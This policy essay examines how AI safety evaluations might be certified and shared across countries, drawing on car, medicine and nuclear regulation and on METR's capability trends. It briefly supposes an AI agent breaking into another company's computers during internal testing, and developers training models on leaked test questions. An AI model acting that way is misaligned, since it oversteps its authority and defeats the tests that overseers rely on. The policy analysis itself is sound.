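Many AI evaluations also need an examiner to choose the prompts, get the best performance out of the model and decide whether a vague answer would help a criminal. Suppose a model passes if at least 87 percent of its answers to 400 prompts are acceptable, and the developer's examiner would accept 90 percent of its answers on average. If that examiner repeated the test with similar prompts, the model would fail about 2 percent of the time. With a slightly stricter government examiner, who would accept 86 percent on average, it would fail about 70 percent of the time. Neither examiner has made a mistake, but the developer can't know whether a government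 test will contradict its own declaration that the model passes.

As with cars, prior approval avoids this uncertainty by making the judgement final before release, though not necessarily more accurate. Evaluations that depend on judgement therefore fit prior approval better than self-certification.

A government that relies on developers' declarations can avoid the problem by limiting the law to things that are easy to check. California has largely done this by requiring developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Automatic grading may eventually make more tests repeatable, but AI judges often disagreed with people in the joint test of agents. If a country required developers to certify their own models against a pass mark that depends on judgement, and few disputes followed, that would be good evidence against the parallel with the older cases.

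#### Where the parallel breaks

NHTSA insisted on objective tests because the Safety Act requires them, and the United States has no general AI law with a similar condition. American law also lets FDA reviewers use their judgement when they assess medicines and implants before sale. The American tradition of letting carmakers certify their own cars is therefore a poor guide to what Congress might choose for AI.

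A wrong declaration can also be easier to correct for AI. Recalling a headlight means bringing in every affected car, while a developer can change or withdraw an online model within hours. Checks after release are therefore more practical for AI than for cars, unless the harm is immediate. They help much less if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone may have kept a copy.

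For some models, approval before sale would come too late. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now appear earlier, during development. Unlike a headlight, which can't dazzle anyone until it leaves the factory, an AI agent might do harm during internal testing, for example by breaking into another company's computers. Belfield suggests that governments could require evidence of safety before a large training run begins.

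Type approval also assumes that every car will match the approved design. AI developers often update a model or give it new tools, and each change may affect its behaviour. Aviation authorities scrutinise minor changes less, but there is no agreed definition of a minor change to an AI model.

### Secrecy and rivalry

Secrecy and military rivalry played little part in the disputes over kettles and cars, so those cases offer less help here.

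NHTSA can publish its exact limits for glare because they help manufacturers build better headlights. An institute that published its test questions about making a pathogen might help someone make one, and developers could train their models to do well on those questions. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute favours openness about the purpose and method of an evaluation but would withhold sensitive biological and hacking material. The American government has been more secretive, and had disclosed neither its voluntary testing framework nor the metrics as of August, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

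A government will hesitate to rely on a test it can't see, but two institutes could build some trust without sharing their test questions. Suppose both test the same ten models and give each a pass or a fail. If their verdicts matched only by chance, with even odds for each model, the institutes would agree on nine or more about 1 percent of the time. Agreement that strong would suggest that the tests measure something similar, as long as the ten include models that ought to fail.

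Close allies will probably go further and share sensitive tests in small groups. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to exchange information on frontier AI risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). This prediction carries moderate confidence and would be wrong if governments shared none of these tests with one another through 2029.

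Rivalry between the United States and China is harder to work around. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by Chinese and British researchers, blames export controls and "zero-sum" thinking for leaving less room for cooperation.

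Rivals can still agree on safety. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped found the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, and the United States and China both voted for the global rules on self-driving cars in June 2026. But testing an AI model's hacking ability can reveal a military advantage, which testing a car's brakes usually doesn't. The United States and China will therefore probably not run a joint evaluation of dangerous AI capabilities by the end of 2029. Confidence in this prediction is high, and a single published joint evaluation would refute it.

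### Tests that age faster than standards

METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

International standards often take about three years to write. If models' time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double 36/3.6 = 10 times in that period and grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. A committee might begin work when models can handle tasks that take a person an hour and publish when they can handle tasks that take about half a working year. The AI Act standards have taken longer than three years, with about 41 months between the Commission's request for them and the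 first listing of one.

The trend may not hold. The essay *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written in early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure still equates to tenfold growth a year. The table shows how much longer tasks would become while a committee worked.

| Growth in time horizon | Over 6 months | Over 18 months | Over 36 months |
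|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 3 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| Threefold a year | 1.7 times | 5 times | 27 times |
| Twofold a year | 1.4 times | 3 times | 8 times |

Even at the older, slower pace, a test designed at the start of a three-year process would probably be too easy by the end. The figures don't mean models become 1,000 times more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and many dangerous activities involve such tasks.

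#### Processes or thresholds?

The speed of AI progress is a good argument against writing a particular test and score into law, but a weaker one against thresholds in general. A rule that a model must score below 40 percent on a certain set of hacking puzzles could be outdated within a year. A rule that a model must not enable an unskilled person to shut down a hospital would still make sense, though evaluators would need new tests to check it. China's pass marks for chatbots may also last fairly well, because they mostly concern what a model refuses to say rather than how capable it is.

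Governments could therefore define unacceptable outcomes in law, agree on a process for choosing and reporting tests, and let evaluators replace the tests often. The UN's automated driving rules take a similar approach.

Jurisdictions that share a process can still reach different verdicts. A shared process also makes it easier for a careless developer to argue that its evidence is good enough, whereas a clear limit, even a crude one, is easier to enforce.

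Faveri and colleagues drew related lessons from fields including nanotechnology and the internet. They recommend adaptable rules, early agreement on definitions and measurement, and ways to verify claims. Agreeing early on how to measure seems less risky than agreeing early on a particular test, because evaluators can keep the same terms and reporting rules after they replace the test questions.

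### Common files and common tests

*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a machine learning conference paper, proposes a standard machine-readable file that would accompany an AI system across borders. The file would cover the system's purpose, known limits, bias, energy use and the origin of its training data. The paper's example is a hypothetical tool that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. Its file contains two bias scores, a warning that nobody has validated the tool for children, and a note that the EU would class it as high-risk. Each regulator would read the same file and apply its own limits.

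The proposal resembles the common application file for medicines, a promising precedent because regulators could adopt that file and still make their own decisions. The proposal could also spread without a treaty if large buyers demanded it. Wasi and colleagues give the example of the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that the American government began to require from its suppliers.

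However, a common file can't show that the evaluation behind a score was good. A digital signature proves that nobody has altered the score since the developer signed it, but the developer may have chosen an easy test. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge this and want independent auditors to repeat key tests. Their core measurements also leave out hacking and biological weapons, the risks from the largest models that most concern governments.

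Common evaluations by government institutes deal with those risks more directly. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), nine governments and nine companies committed to a common evaluation framework and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository. The signatories include Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

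That criticism is fair, since the declaration has no penalties, but it may matter less at this stage. Joint AI tests could lead to a common standard like the one that helped shared factory audits of medical devices succeed. But a joint test that no regulator needs will produce papers and little convergence, so France's institute usefully advises settling first what decision an evaluation will inform and what result would change that decision.

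### An international agency

Belfield proposes an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the agency would check that national systems met common safeguards. Countries that didn't meet the safeguards could not import the most advanced AI chips. This would supply the incentive that AI otherwise lacks, because developers would need their own government to comply before they could buy chips, much as airlines need foreign governments to accept their aircraft.

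The plan depends on a few countries controlling the chip supply and on the best models continuing to need enormous computing power. Belfield says the plan would be much less attractive if developers found a way around that need. It also depends on the United States and its allies agreeing to withhold chips according to common rules instead of their own interests.

Nuclear inspection is a better precedent for measuring AI resources than for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and they could count chips or check how much computing power a data centre used. The release decision requires judgement, so an international agency that made it would face the same disagreements as national regulators. The agency would be more likely to succeed if it began by verifying computing power and investigating serious incidents.

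Support for some kind of agency is growing. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN members to explore one that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross agreed thresholds. The World Internet Conference's report calls for the UN to be at the centre and suggests learning from the IAEA's inspections and the WTO's system for settling disputes. However, the United States and China were missing from the call when it appeared, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), and an agency could do little about the leading developers without their governments' cooperation.

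Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, argues for building expertise in many institutions and connecting them through common standards. He worries that governments without their own experts will depend on the companies they regulate for evidence. His internet analogy is only partly convincing, because an institute can ignore a common AI test and carry on as before, unlike a network that ignores internet standards and can't exchange data with the rest. His concern about expertise is more convincing, since the 1998 device annex stalled largely because too few bodies were ready to do the assessments, and a new agency would need the same scarce evaluators.

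### Accepting another country's results

Suppose four governments each want three weeks to test a new model before its release. If they test it one after another, the developer waits 12 weeks. If one tests it and the others accept the results, the developer waits three. The extra nine weeks matter a great deal in this industry because, at METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles in less than 18 weeks.

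The governments could also save those nine weeks by testing at the same time, if the developer can support four teams at once. Mutual recognition would then save staff and computing costs but little time. Those costs are small for a company that spends billions on a model, though not for a start-up or a small country's institute.

The record of the 1998 agreement suggests that AI regulators would need clear legal powers and years of experience with each other's work before they could recognize foreign test results. A law that lets a regulator rely on such results would therefore be a better sign of progress than another declaration.

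Countries will probably start by recognizing each other's results on narrow tests that a computer can grade, such as whether a model solves a fixed set of hacking puzzles. Two countries might do this by the end of 2029, but confidence in that forecast is low because the necessary laws don't exist yet. They are much less likely to recognize each other's decisions to release a model.

### Could early agreement make testing worse?

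A shared test may be a bad one because the science of evaluation is young, and standardizing early could discourage evaluators from looking for something better. Once several countries have written the same test into their rules, each may wait for the others before replacing it. This would be a form of the "excess inertia" that Farrell and Saloner described, but caused by committees rather than old equipment.

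Separate tests also catch more dangerous capabilities than a shared test does. Suppose two institutes' tests each miss a certain dangerous capability 20 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Both will miss it only 4 percent of the time. If the institutes share one test, they will miss it 20 percent of the time. However, two tests also produce more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10 percent of safe models, 19 percent of safe models will fail at least one test.

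These are good reasons to avoid a single compulsory test, but not to keep every difference. Institutes can use different methods to look for dangerous capabilities while sharing definitions and a reporting format, since incompatible paperwork doesn't help them find more dangers.

To keep standards from becoming outdated, Wasi and colleagues propose a stable core that changes every few years and separate modules that change faster. If committees revised the modules every six months, task lengths would grow about threefold between versions at the current pace, which is far more manageable than 1,000-fold. But frequent revisions would add to companies' compliance work, and small developers would find it hardest to keep up.

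### Agreement among companies

Companies may converge on one global practice without waiting for governments because of the Brussels effect, since one version is often cheaper than two. They are also making joint promises. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that accepted ten principles for responsible development, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

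Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a more ambitious plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that the authority would set standards for pre-release tests and incident reports and certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027.

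Such a body could work much faster than ISO and update its tests whenever a new model made them too easy. The plan is based on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, but it is weaker than that comparison suggests. A federal agency supervises FINRA, while the AI companies intend to proceed without government oversight, and nobody has set out what would happen to a member that broke the rules. Established companies could also write standards that smaller rivals can't afford to meet, much like the monopolist in Jørgensen and Schröder's model.

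Companies will therefore probably agree on standard tests and reports sooner than governments can, but these agreements will be least reliable where a company has the most to gain by ignoring them. AI developers that sell mostly in one country, or that publish their models' weights and leave others to deploy them, are in a similar position to the makers of American pickups that may not meet the international pedestrian rule.
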